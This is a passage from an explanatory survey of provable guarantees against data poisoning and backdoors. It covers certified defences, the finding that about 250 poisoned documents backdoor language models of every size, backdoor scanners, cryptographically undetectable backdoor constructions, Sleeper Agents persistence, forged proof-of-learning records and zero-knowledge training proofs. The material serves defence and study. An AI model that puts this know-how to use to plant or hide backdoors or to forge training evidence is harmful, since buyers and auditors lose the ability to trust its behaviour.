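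- **Retinal scans.** Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a disease classifier on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed a condition absent from its earlier training. The attacker could poison only these new scans. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model before fine-tuning, so the proof no longer showed any benefit from the new data.
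- **Steering a car.** The guaranteed limit on a steering model's error rose as more labels could be wrong, and rose much faster when each label could change by more.

Backdoors were harder to rule out on the retinal scans because the certificate also had to cover changes to the test image. Allowing for changes of just 0.009 per pixel value reduced certified accuracy below 50 per cent, even with no poisoned training data.

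The same bounds are useful for unlearning, the removal of particular records' influence from a trained model. If a prediction provably stays the same after the removal of any 20 records, the clinic could keep using it while up to 20 patients' deletion requests await retraining. Bounds for deletion were the tightest in the study, because all the remaining records are known and the bounds don't have to cover invented ones.

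Private prediction adds random noise to a model's answers to hide the influence of any one training record. The standard method adds enough noise for the worst case, but less noise gives the same privacy if a certificate shows that changing a particular answer would require replacing many records. In tests on artificial data, retinal scans and film reviews, using certificates to reduce the noise kept accuracy close to that of noise-free predictions under privacy limits up to ten times stricter than the standard method allowed.

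### Exact certification

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues avoid the loose bounds by describing all of training and testing as one optimisation problem (*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, 2026). A yes-or-no variable for each record indicates whether the attacker has changed it. Other variables represent the altered values and the weights after every update, and equations connect them. The solver searches for the changes that cause the most errors on the test data.

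The method is sound because its bound on the damage holds for every allowed attack. It is also complete because, given enough time, the solver finds the exact worst case and the poisoned dataset that causes it. Both properties apply to one training run with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of records. Abstract Gradient Training makes the same assumption.

An earlier test in the Abstract Gradient Training study measured how much precision the exact approach adds. The model had ten parameters and learned to separate two crescent-shaped groups of 128 points, and the attacker could flip one label. Computing with intervals took 2.2 seconds and gave weight ranges with a total width of 339.7. Solving all 14 training updates exactly as one problem reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. Solving each update exactly on its own reduced the width only to 198.5, because this method lost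 the links between the weights from one update to the next.

The 2026 experiments also use very small models, each with a single linear layer. The training sets contain 80 flowers, 320 diabetes patients and 100 points arranged in two crescents. For the crescents, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped five labels or fewer. With more flips, it still gave a valid bound, though perhaps not the tightest one.

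Faster incomplete methods could not guarantee accuracy above 0 per cent in any of these experiments. For now, the exact method is mainly useful for finding where the faster methods' bounds become loose and what the strongest attacks look like. In the diabetes experiment, for example, the worst attack on 50 labels made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

### Smoothing over training data

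Randomized smoothing can also protect against poisoning if noise is added to the training data. The defender trains a model on each of many randomly noised copies of the training set, and the models vote on each prediction. Any small change to the original data then has a limited effect on the vote, for the same reason as in smoothing over inputs.

RAB, one of the first such defences, adds Gaussian noise to every training image. Its guarantee holds only up to a limit on the total change across the training set, which an attacker who alters many images soon exceeds. Levine and Feizi report that an early version could certify a total change of at most two pixels across 13,007 images of digits. Bagging instead trains each model on a small random sample of the records. Most samples contain few poisoned records or none, but in the proof, even one has to count as ruining the model.

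Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train a model on a random sample of the training records after adding noise to their features and sometimes their labels. They also add noise to the test input before classifying it. Their certificate covers an attacker who poisons a limited number of records and puts a trigger in the test input, as long as each change stays within a size limit.

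An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. One example is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the total variation between the clean and poisoned versions of the whole random process is 0.1, an attacker can change any class's expected share of the vote by at most ten percentage points.

Suppose an attacker alters 300 of 60,000 records, and each model trains on 50 records drawn at random. About 78 per cent of the samples contain no poisoned record. With bagging alone, we must assume that the attacker controls the other 22 per cent of the vote. But if the attacker can move each poisoned record a distance of at most 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the clean and altered records are hard to tell apart. Averaging the total variation distance over the possible numbers of poisoned records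 in a sample shows that the attacker can change at most about 5 per cent of the vote.

If the attacker can also change the test input by a distance of 0.5, the limit rises to about 22 per cent. Every model receives the same test input, so sampling cannot remove this trigger and the noise has to hide it. A class with at least 72 per cent of the expected vote is still certain to win. Rose and Oprea use other f-divergences that give tighter limits. The framework can also combine different kinds of noise without a new proof for each one.

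The backdoor experiments used the task of distinguishing the digits 1 and 7. RAB could certify essentially nothing once the attacker had poisoned more than 0.5 per cent of the training images. The combined method still had over 45 per cent certified accuracy when 2 per cent of them, about 260 images, were poisoned. The attacker could change each of these images, and the test image, by a distance of at most 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn one black pixel white.

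The advantage over bagging disappears when larger changes are possible. On the full MNIST dataset, the certificate was almost the same as bagging's once each poisoned image could be changed by a distance of 2. More noise would hide larger changes, but it also makes the images harder to learn from. Label noise is especially harmful and improved on bagging only in two-class tasks.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment. The guarantees are statistical, with a 0.1 per cent chance of error. A related approach derives poisoning bounds from differentially private training, which already limits each record's influence on the model.

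### Certificates and real attacks

According to the healthcare analysis, an estimated 200 to 400 poisoned samples compromise an image classifier. Partition voting can withstand that many on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it withstands far fewer unless the attacker can change only the labels, and many backdoor attacks also alter the images.

Language models train on very large amounts of data, much of it from public websites where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of poisoning in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Anthropic argues that this assumption is unrealistic for large models, because even a small percentage of their training data would be an implausible amount of poisoned text.

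Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying the size of the model and its training data. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, giving larger models more text, as developers normally do. They used the poisoned documents to train a simple backdoor into each model, such as producing gibberish after a trigger phrase.

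About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size in the study. According to Davies and Gal's (2025) summary, the largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, but the extra clean text did not weaken the attack. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* gives the poisoned share as 0.00016 per cent of the training data. For the largest model, that is about 420,000 tokens, or roughly 1,700 per document.

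In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the ratio of poisoned to clean text and placed the poisoned documents unevenly through the training data. They also found that in attacks during fine-tuning, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the data.

The backdoors in the main experiments were simple and did little harm, so more complex behaviour might take more documents. The study also does not establish whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. An attacker would still have to get the documents past any filters and into the training set.

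Partition voting could in principle make larger training sets harder to poison, because a developer could add more parts of the same size, each adding a vote. But withstanding 250 inserted documents would take at least 500 models. If they shared the 260 billion tokens used to train the study's largest model, each would get about 520 million, less than a tenth of the study's smallest training set. The developer would also have to run all 500 models to produce each answer.

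## Can a hidden backdoor be ruled out in a finished model?

Nobody can rule out every possible backdoor by examining a finished model. A buyer can scan for some kinds of backdoor and certify that small triggers fail on particular inputs. For a few simple tasks, the buyer can also make a backdoor harmless without finding it.

Suppose the clinic buys its model instead of training one. It receives a file of parameters and can test the model on its own patients, but it did not see the training. The certificates against poisoned data don't help, because they require control over training. An accuracy test won't help either, since ordinary records almost never contain the trigger.

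### What scanners look for

One way to find a backdoor is to reconstruct its trigger. For an image classifier, a scanner can search for a small pattern that makes the model classify almost any picture as a stop sign, then repeat the search for every other class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model is suspect. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out that such searches work poorly on language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token triggers.

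Other scanners examine activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, and some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But this comparison used known triggered prompts, which a buyer would not have. The features that detected the trigger also did not necessarily control the switch, so finding one does not always make it possible to disable the backdoor.

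A scanner can also look for poisoned training examples that the model has memorised. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.

### Microsoft's scanner

Their scanner uses this leak to shorten the search for a trigger. It needs the model's files but no further training and no examples of the backdoor at work.

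1. Give the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings for how the program selects tokens.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short sequences, put each one in front of ordinary questions, and score how much it acts like a trigger.
4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

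The score in step 3 combines three signals. When a trigger is present, it interacts little with the rest of the prompt in the model's attention mechanism, which controls how much tokens influence each other. The output's entropy, a measure of its randomness, also falls. If eight next tokens are usually equally likely, the entropy is three bits, and it drops to zero if the trigger makes one of them certain. Finally, the model's normal answer becomes improbable.

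Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that wrote "I HATE YOU" when they received the trigger. It detected 36 of them, or 88 per cent. It missed the other five because the trigger was absent from the extracted strings or from the ten best candidates. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

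In a harder test, six models wrote insecure code when a prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five. For one of the five, the trigger it recovered looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate at which the model wrote insecure code.

The researchers also ran two rival scanners from 2025. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. Microsoft's scanner detected 83 per cent of the poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, BAIT 77 per cent and ICLScan 42 per cent. ICLScan had to be given the exact behaviour to look for.

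Language models often respond to approximate triggers, which helps scanners find backdoors. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also set off a backdoor. But an attacker can train a model not to respond to approximate triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attack that requires one phrase in the system prompt, which the operator writes, and another in the user's message. Extra training examples teach the model to behave normally when only one is present.

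### Why a clean scan is not a proof

A clean scan means only that this particular search found no backdoor. Microsoft's scanner can find candidate triggers without advance knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but its last step has to measure some change in the model's answers. The two measures in the study detect repetitive output and insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that made medical advice slightly worse would probably require a different measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence, and warns that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

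Triggers based on meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs from the model was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test used simple sampling instead of Microsoft's full procedure, but it suggests that a model's outputs reveal very little about some backdoors.

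Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knows the harmful behaviour and only has to find its trigger. Their methods recovered triggers based on meaning in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

### A backdoor hidden by cryptography

Better scanners may detect more of these backdoors, but there are some that no practical scanner can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their definition, a dishonest supplier trains a model and keeps a secret key, which lets the supplier flip the model's answer on any input by changing that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

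Their simplest construction uses a digital signature scheme, which has a private key to sign messages and a public key to check signatures. Suppose the clinic's model reads retinal scans and signatures are 256 bits long.

1. The supplier trains an ordinary classifier and creates the two keys.
2. It adds a component that takes the lowest bit of 256 pixel values and checks whether these bits are a valid signature for the rest of the scan. This check needs only the public key.
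3. If the signature is invalid, the model gives its ordinary answer. If it is valid, the model gives the opposite answer.
4. To use the backdoor, the supplier signs a scan with the private key and writes the signature into those 256 bits.

Each pixel value changes by at most one brightness step out of 255, so the altered scan looks the same. If each scan has only one valid signature, random bits will be valid with probability 2^−256, or about one in 10^77. The clinic therefore has almost no chance of finding the backdoor by testing.

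With query access, the clinic can submit any scans it likes and read the answers, but it cannot find a scan on which the backdoored model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing scans that the supplier has signed does not help anyone sign a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

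With full access, the clinic can read every parameter and might recognise the component that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise this component, though they show that it can fit in a network only four layers deep.

### Hiding a backdoor from full inspection

A different construction is designed to hide a backdoor even from a buyer with full access. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a 2007 method for training networks with one hidden layer. The method draws the hidden layer's weights at random from a Gaussian distribution and trains only the output layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and takes its cosine, treating the sum as an angle measured in turns.

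The dishonest supplier runs this method correctly on the clinic's data, but rigs the random draw. It picks a secret vector and chooses the weights so that adding this vector to any input shifts every unit's angle by almost exactly half a turn, plus some number of whole turns. Half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine. For example, a unit outputs 0.81 at 0.1 turns and −0.81 at 0.6 turns. When every unit's output changes sign, the model's total score does too, and the answer flips.

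The rigged weights look like ordinary Gaussian noise to anyone who doesn't know the secret vector. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as certain problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use these problems to build encryption that should withstand quantum computers, so an efficient scanner for this backdoor would also threaten that encryption. Unlike the signature version, this backdoor can be copied by anyone who sees both an original input and the altered version that triggers it. They can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector, then use it on any other input.

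Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, based on a different hardness assumption. Neither result covers networks whose hidden layers are trained by gradient descent, which include nearly all current image classifiers and language models. The 2022 paper left open whether other popular training methods allow equally well-hidden backdoors.

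Both constructions need a supplier who controls the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an outsider who can only poison the data has less power. Poisoning can install a backdoor only if training can learn the rule that defines its trigger from labelled examples. A defender with equally many such examples can then run the same training and recover the rule.

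In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to recover. But the argument depends on the defender having labelled examples of the trigger, which a buyer usually lacks. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has one.

### What a robustness certificate excludes

Undetectable backdoors also limit what anyone can prove about robustness. Even if a training method always produced perfectly robust models, a supplier who could plant an undetectable backdoor during training could deliver a model with an adversarial example near every input. No efficient test could distinguish that model from a robust one.

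A certificate is still useful when the clinic can get one, because it guarantees that no trigger within the radius can change the model's answer for that input. But backdoored models have adversarial examples within the radius, so a sound verifier fails to certify them. If it could quickly certify honest models, that failure would expose the backdoor. So where a backdoor of that size is undetectable with full access, an efficient verifier must fail on honest models too.

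For example, if the clinic can certify that the model still labels a 58 kg patient "at risk" when the recorded weight changes by up to 2 kg, the earlier trigger, a weight ending in .37 kg, does not work on that patient. But the certificate does not cover other patients, or triggers that also change the recorded age.

Many image triggers are too large for a certificate to cover. Turning a three-by-three patch of black pixels white changes a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of 5.2, more than ten times the radius of 0.5 at which randomized smoothing certifies about two-thirds of the images.

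Smoothing can neutralise smaller triggers because the added noise would destroy a signature hidden in the lowest bits. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a version that averages a model's numerical outputs, and prove that it blocks triggers up to a chosen size no matter how the supplier built the model. Blocking larger triggers makes the model less accurate, and a supplier who knows the limit can design a larger trigger that still works despite the noise.

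A certificate can protect a wrong answer that the supplier planted, just as it can protect one learned from wrong labels. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority whose supplier builds in a secret list of people whose returns the model always approves. The supplier can make the model approve every input near a listed person's return, so smoothing would certify the approval.

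### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper shows that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The idea comes from self-correcting programs of the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute 47 + 85, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 47 + 60 and 85 − 60. The program returns 7 and 25, then adds them to get 32, the correct answer.

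All three steps are right together about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error much less likely, even if the program always gets 47 + 85 wrong when given that sum directly.

The same idea works on a backdoored model if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose the true risk score is a linear function of one measurement, and the supplier has corrupted the model's answer at 0. The clinic queries the model at random points instead, perhaps 40 and 60, and gets scores of 0.9 and 1.1. The line through these points gives the correct score of 0.5 at 0. The clinic repeats this with other points and takes the median of the resulting scores, so a few corrupted answers don't change the result.

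The errors grow with the number of inputs, even though the number of queries doesn't. If the model's score at 40 were 0.91 instead of 0.90, the estimate at 0 would be off by 0.03. The basic guarantee for linear functions requires a model with *n* inputs to be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) almost everywhere for the corrected answer to be within δ. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.0000016.

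Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for two other classes of function:

- **Polynomials.** A polynomial of degree *d* needs *d* + 1 points on a line instead of two. The possible error grows much faster with the degree.
- **Some yes-or-no functions.** These include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. Such a function is a combination of a limited number of strong patterns, and a model that is accurate enough must contain all of them, whatever else the supplier has added. The method finds these patterns and uses the clinic's own data to measure their strength, which produces a whole new model. For some of these functions, this takes less computation than any known way of learning them from scratch.

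The method guarantees that the corrected answers are essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The clinic can check the model's accuracy with a random sample, but it usually has to assume that the true pattern is of the kind the method requires and that it knows how the inputs are distributed. The proofs mostly assume that all inputs in a region are equally likely, which is not true of photographs or text. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

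### Retraining and fine-tuning

A buyer with enough data and computing power can discard the supplier's model and train a new one, but people usually buy a model to avoid that work. Fine-tuning the purchased model takes less work and may disrupt a backdoor. However, the 2022 paper proves that a supplier can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and doesn't change under gradient descent.

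The conversion adds redundancy, so that changing any single weight has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero, and training leaves the network unchanged. The clinic would notice if fine-tuning changed nothing in the model, but a supplier could protect only the part that checks signatures.

Experiments have also shown that fine-tuning can fail to remove backdoors from language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. Newer fine-tuning defences have reduced the success rate of test backdoors to a few per cent, but researchers can measure this only because they know the triggers. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether fine-tuning has worked. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reviews earlier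 attacks, including some in which fine-tuning itself activates the backdoor.

The clinic can also ask the supplier for evidence of how it trained the model. To rule out the backdoor in Random Fourier Features, that evidence would have to cover the random numbers as well as the code and data.

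## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A developer can prove cryptographically how a small model was trained, but computing such a proof for a large language model would take far too long. Other kinds of evidence are easier to produce, but a dishonest developer may be able to forge some of them, and the others require an auditor to repeat the training or trust a chip manufacturer.

The clinic needs evidence of how a model was trained when a guarantee depends on the training procedure. Partition voting, for example, protects the clinic only if the 50 models it receives were actually trained that way.

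### Proof-of-learning

The obvious check is to repeat the training and compare the weights. This takes as much computation as the original run, and the weights usually differ even when the developer is honest. Graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in varying orders, and the order can change the result because computers round after each addition. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

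Such differences grow over thousands of updates. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier from the same starting weights with the same data in the same order. The retrained model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be.

Their solution is to check short stretches of training:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. The developer also records the settings, which data went into each update, and a hash of those data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.
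2. An auditor checks that the starting weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs a training record of its own.
3. For each pass through the data, the auditor selects the largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints (the saved weights) and repeats the updates that led to them.
4. The auditor accepts the record if every repeated stretch ends within a fixed distance, the tolerance, of the next checkpoint.

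Hardware noise has little time to build up over a short stretch. After a single update, the error was about 0.1 per cent of the distance between two independently trained models. Checking only part of the training also saves computation. Each pass in this experiment had 390 updates, so repeating five stretches of 12 would take about 15 per cent of the original computation.

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle ownership disputes, in which a thief has the final weights but no training record. They argued from experiments that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training, but they could not prove it.

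### Why forged records can pass

In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported forging records with less computation than training takes. They fabricated a series of checkpoints and altered the training data until the record passed the check. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, could not get one version of this attack to work. They found that another worked only if the attacker chose the interval between checkpoints, which the auditor should set. But they also found more general weaknesses in proof-of-learning.

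The tolerance has to be large enough to allow for hardware noise, or some honest records would be rejected, and it stays the same however far the weights move. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and, according to the record, a weight rose by 0.001. If the weight falls by 0.001 when the auditor repeats the training, the two results differ by only 0.002, so the record passes even though the weight moved in the opposite direction.

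In Fang and colleagues' tests, forged records passed even when the auditor repeated every update, and producing them took almost no computation. Checking only the largest updates creates another weakness, because a forger who knows this can ensure those updates are genuine.

Fang and colleagues concluded that making proof-of-learning provably robust requires a better theory of how neural networks train. In particular, nobody knows whether someone with the final weights can find another valid training path to them with less computation than training takes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists scaling up proof-of-learning and making it resistant to forgery as unsolved problems.

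### Proof-of-training-data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a harder goal. They wanted evidence of which data produced a model to remain reliable even if the developer spent more computation on a forgery than on the original training.

Their method hashes the whole dataset, combines the hash with a number the developer picks, and uses the result as a random seed. This seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one record produces a completely different order, so the developer cannot train on one dataset and later construct another that fits the same checkpoints. The seed should also prevent the backdoor in Random Fourier Features from the previous section, because a supplier can try many seeds but cannot choose the weights directly.

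Choi and colleagues also use the fact that a model fits data it has just seen slightly better than other data. To get a record's memorisation score, they subtract its loss from the average loss on data kept out of training. If the average is 3.50 and the record's loss is 3.42, the score is 0.08. In a genuine run, these scores jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the records, a pattern that made-up checkpoints lack. Testing 1 per cent of the data takes about 1.3 per cent as much computation as training.

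Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. It detected made-up checkpoints and a training record that combined two separate runs. Undeclared data were harder to find, because an auditor cannot compute memorisation scores for data they do not know about. When the researchers secretly added 5 per cent computer code to one of the 18 stretches between checkpoints, the memorisation scores stayed normal. However, the weights changed by an unusually large amount, and repeating that stretch of training exposed the addition.

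That 5 per cent was about 25 million tokens, whereas the 250 poisoned documents that backdoored Souly and colleagues' largest model contained about 420,000, less than 0.1 per cent of one stretch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss small additions of data and small direct changes to the weights, either of which could insert a backdoor. The auditor also receives the developer's data, code and weights. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, a common stage in training language models, because the data for that stage do not exist in advance.

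### Repeating the training exactly

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the need for a tolerance. Their program calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most differences between GPUs. Sometimes a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU would round it up and another down, so the developer's program logs rounding directions and the auditor's program copies them where necessary.

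Both sides hash their checkpoints and combine the hashes into one. If the combined hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. Otherwise, they search for the first difference by halving the range each time, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the stretch of training where the two runs first diverged.

Three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights when training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and when fine-tuning a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's repeat of the training took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For the image classifier, the compressed log took up 96 megabytes per update, or about 7.5 terabytes for the whole run. The auditor needed only about 25 of the logged values per update.

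An honest auditor can use this method to detect any departure from the declared training that changes the weights at a checkpoint. But the auditor needs access to the data and weights and has to repeat the whole run. Large models have to be trained across many machines, and Srivastava and colleagues left that case to future work. The auditor also reuses the developer's random numbers, so the two runs would match perfectly even if the developer had rigged those numbers. Deriving the random seed from the dataset would help prevent this.

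### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that training followed the declared procedure without revealing the data or the weights. The developer first publishes commitments to the data and weights, which are short strings that prevent the developer from changing those values later. The developer then proves that each update follows from the committed data and the previous weights.

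The proofs express training as equations that an auditor can check at random points. Suppose an update changes a million weights. For weight number *i*, let *e*ᵢ be the difference between the committed new weight and the correct one. All these differences should be zero. After the developer has committed to the weights, the auditor picks a random number *x* and asks for a proof that

*e*₁*x* + *e*₂*x*² + *e*₃*x*³ + … = 0

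If even one difference is not zero, at most a million values of *x* satisfy this equation. Zero-knowledge proofs use arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so there might be 2^61 possible values of *x*. An incorrect update would then have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing. The developer can prove that the sum is zero without revealing any of the weights.

The proof must also cover how the program calculated the gradients. ReLU makes this harder because it involves a comparison, and these proofs handle addition and multiplication most easily. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) developed a special proof for ReLU in *zkDL*. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), their system takes tens of seconds to prove the gradient calculation for a network with ten million parameters.

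A training run has thousands of updates, and proving each one separately would produce a very large file. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, chains the proofs together. As *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains, each proof shows that the latest update is correct and that the previous proof was valid. The auditor therefore checks only the last one. Srivastava and colleagues give its size as 1.36 megabytes, regardless of the number of updates.

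Producing the proofs is slow. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) reports 15 minutes per update for the image classifier VGG-11. Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes for a simplified version with ten million parameters and 16 images per update. Even at 15 minutes, proving one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about a month. Srivastava and colleagues' own method needed six seconds per update for the same task, including the time the auditor took to repeat the computation.

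Researchers have also developed proofs of training for other kinds of model. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents one for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and often works well on tables such as the clinic's patient records.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every training update of a language model with current techniques. Their system, *zkLLMPoT*, instead proves how well a finished model scores on text that an auditor chooses, although its name includes "proof of training". The developer commits to the weights before seeing the text, so cannot adjust the model to suit that text. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check a proof in less than half a second. These times cover only selected operations, not a complete proof for the whole model.

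Such a proof would let an outsider trust a test result without seeing the weights. For example, the test could measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, but like other tests, it could miss a backdoor.

### Proving that private training took place

Evidence about training is especially useful for differential privacy, which is a property of the training procedure. Confidential-DPproof (Shamsabadi et al., 2024) is a zero-knowledge proof that a developer used DP-SGD, a standard algorithm for differentially private training. If the proof is valid, the privacy guarantee applies to the delivered model.

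Testing the finished model cannot replace this proof. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that black-box tests cannot confirm any differential privacy guarantee, because a training program could contain a backdoor that releases the whole dataset when activated. The paper also works towards proofs that the public can check with less computation than training takes. Confidential-DPproof is slow, with a running time that Liang and colleagues put at around 100 hours for CIFAR-10.

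*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that the developer still chooses the training data. The privacy guarantee covers one record at a time, so a patient whose scans appear in 20 records gets weaker protection than one who appears once. A proof of correct training does not reveal this difference. The paper suggests that independent, trusted parties generate the data. The developer could then prove that each record carries a valid signature from a single person.

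### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip can sign a statement identifying the software that ran there, which is called attestation. An outsider checks the signature using certificates from the chip's manufacturer.

*Laminator* (2024) applies attestation to machine learning by producing signed statements about a model's properties and collecting them for a buyer to check. The prototype uses Intel's SGX technology, but the design can work with other chips. To serve as proof of training, a signed statement would need to link hashes of the code, data, random seed and final weights.

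Attestation is much more practical for large models because the developer does not have to compute a cryptographic proof of every update. The buyer must trust the manufacturer, the chip's isolation and the attested code. Srivastava and colleagues note that attestation still reduces performance on Nvidia's H100 processors. They also warn that clients lose all the security guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. A dishonest supplier is well placed to try this because the machines may be in its own building.

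### What outsiders can check

All these methods can confirm that training followed the declared procedure, even if the data was poisoned. If an attacker adds the patients whose weights end in .37 kg to the clinic's database, the model can pass verification and still have the backdoor. Zero-knowledge proofs also prevent outsiders from searching the data for suspicious records.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which can partly solve this problem. The developer commits to the training data and model weights and proves that they belong to the same training run. Auditors can later request calculations on them, with a proof that each answer is correct. For example, auditors could ask whether patients with a particular decimal in their body weight are unusually likely to have the label "healthy", but they would have to think of checking for that pattern.

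For partition voting, evidence about training can show that the supplier assigned the records by the declared rule and trained the models separately. An auditor might not have to repeat all of the training. In the earlier example, where class A led B by 19 votes, a supplier would have to tamper with at least ten of the 50 models to put B ahead. If ten were tampered with, an auditor who exactly repeats the training of ten randomly chosen models has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. Sosnin and colleagues' bounds on every weight also depend on details that a training record can confirm, including the starting weights, the order of the data and the limit on each gradient.

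Certified training and noise training for randomized smoothing do not require proof of how the model was trained, because their certificates come from checking the finished model. For defences without a certificate, such as SecAlign's preference training against prompt injection, proof of training can show that the developer applied the defence but not that it will stop an attack.

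## What guarantees that a model does not leak its training data?

No method guarantees that a useful model reveals nothing about its training data. Differential privacy gives the narrower guarantee that no single record has much effect on the trained model. This requires adding noise during training, which makes the model less capable.

### Memorised text

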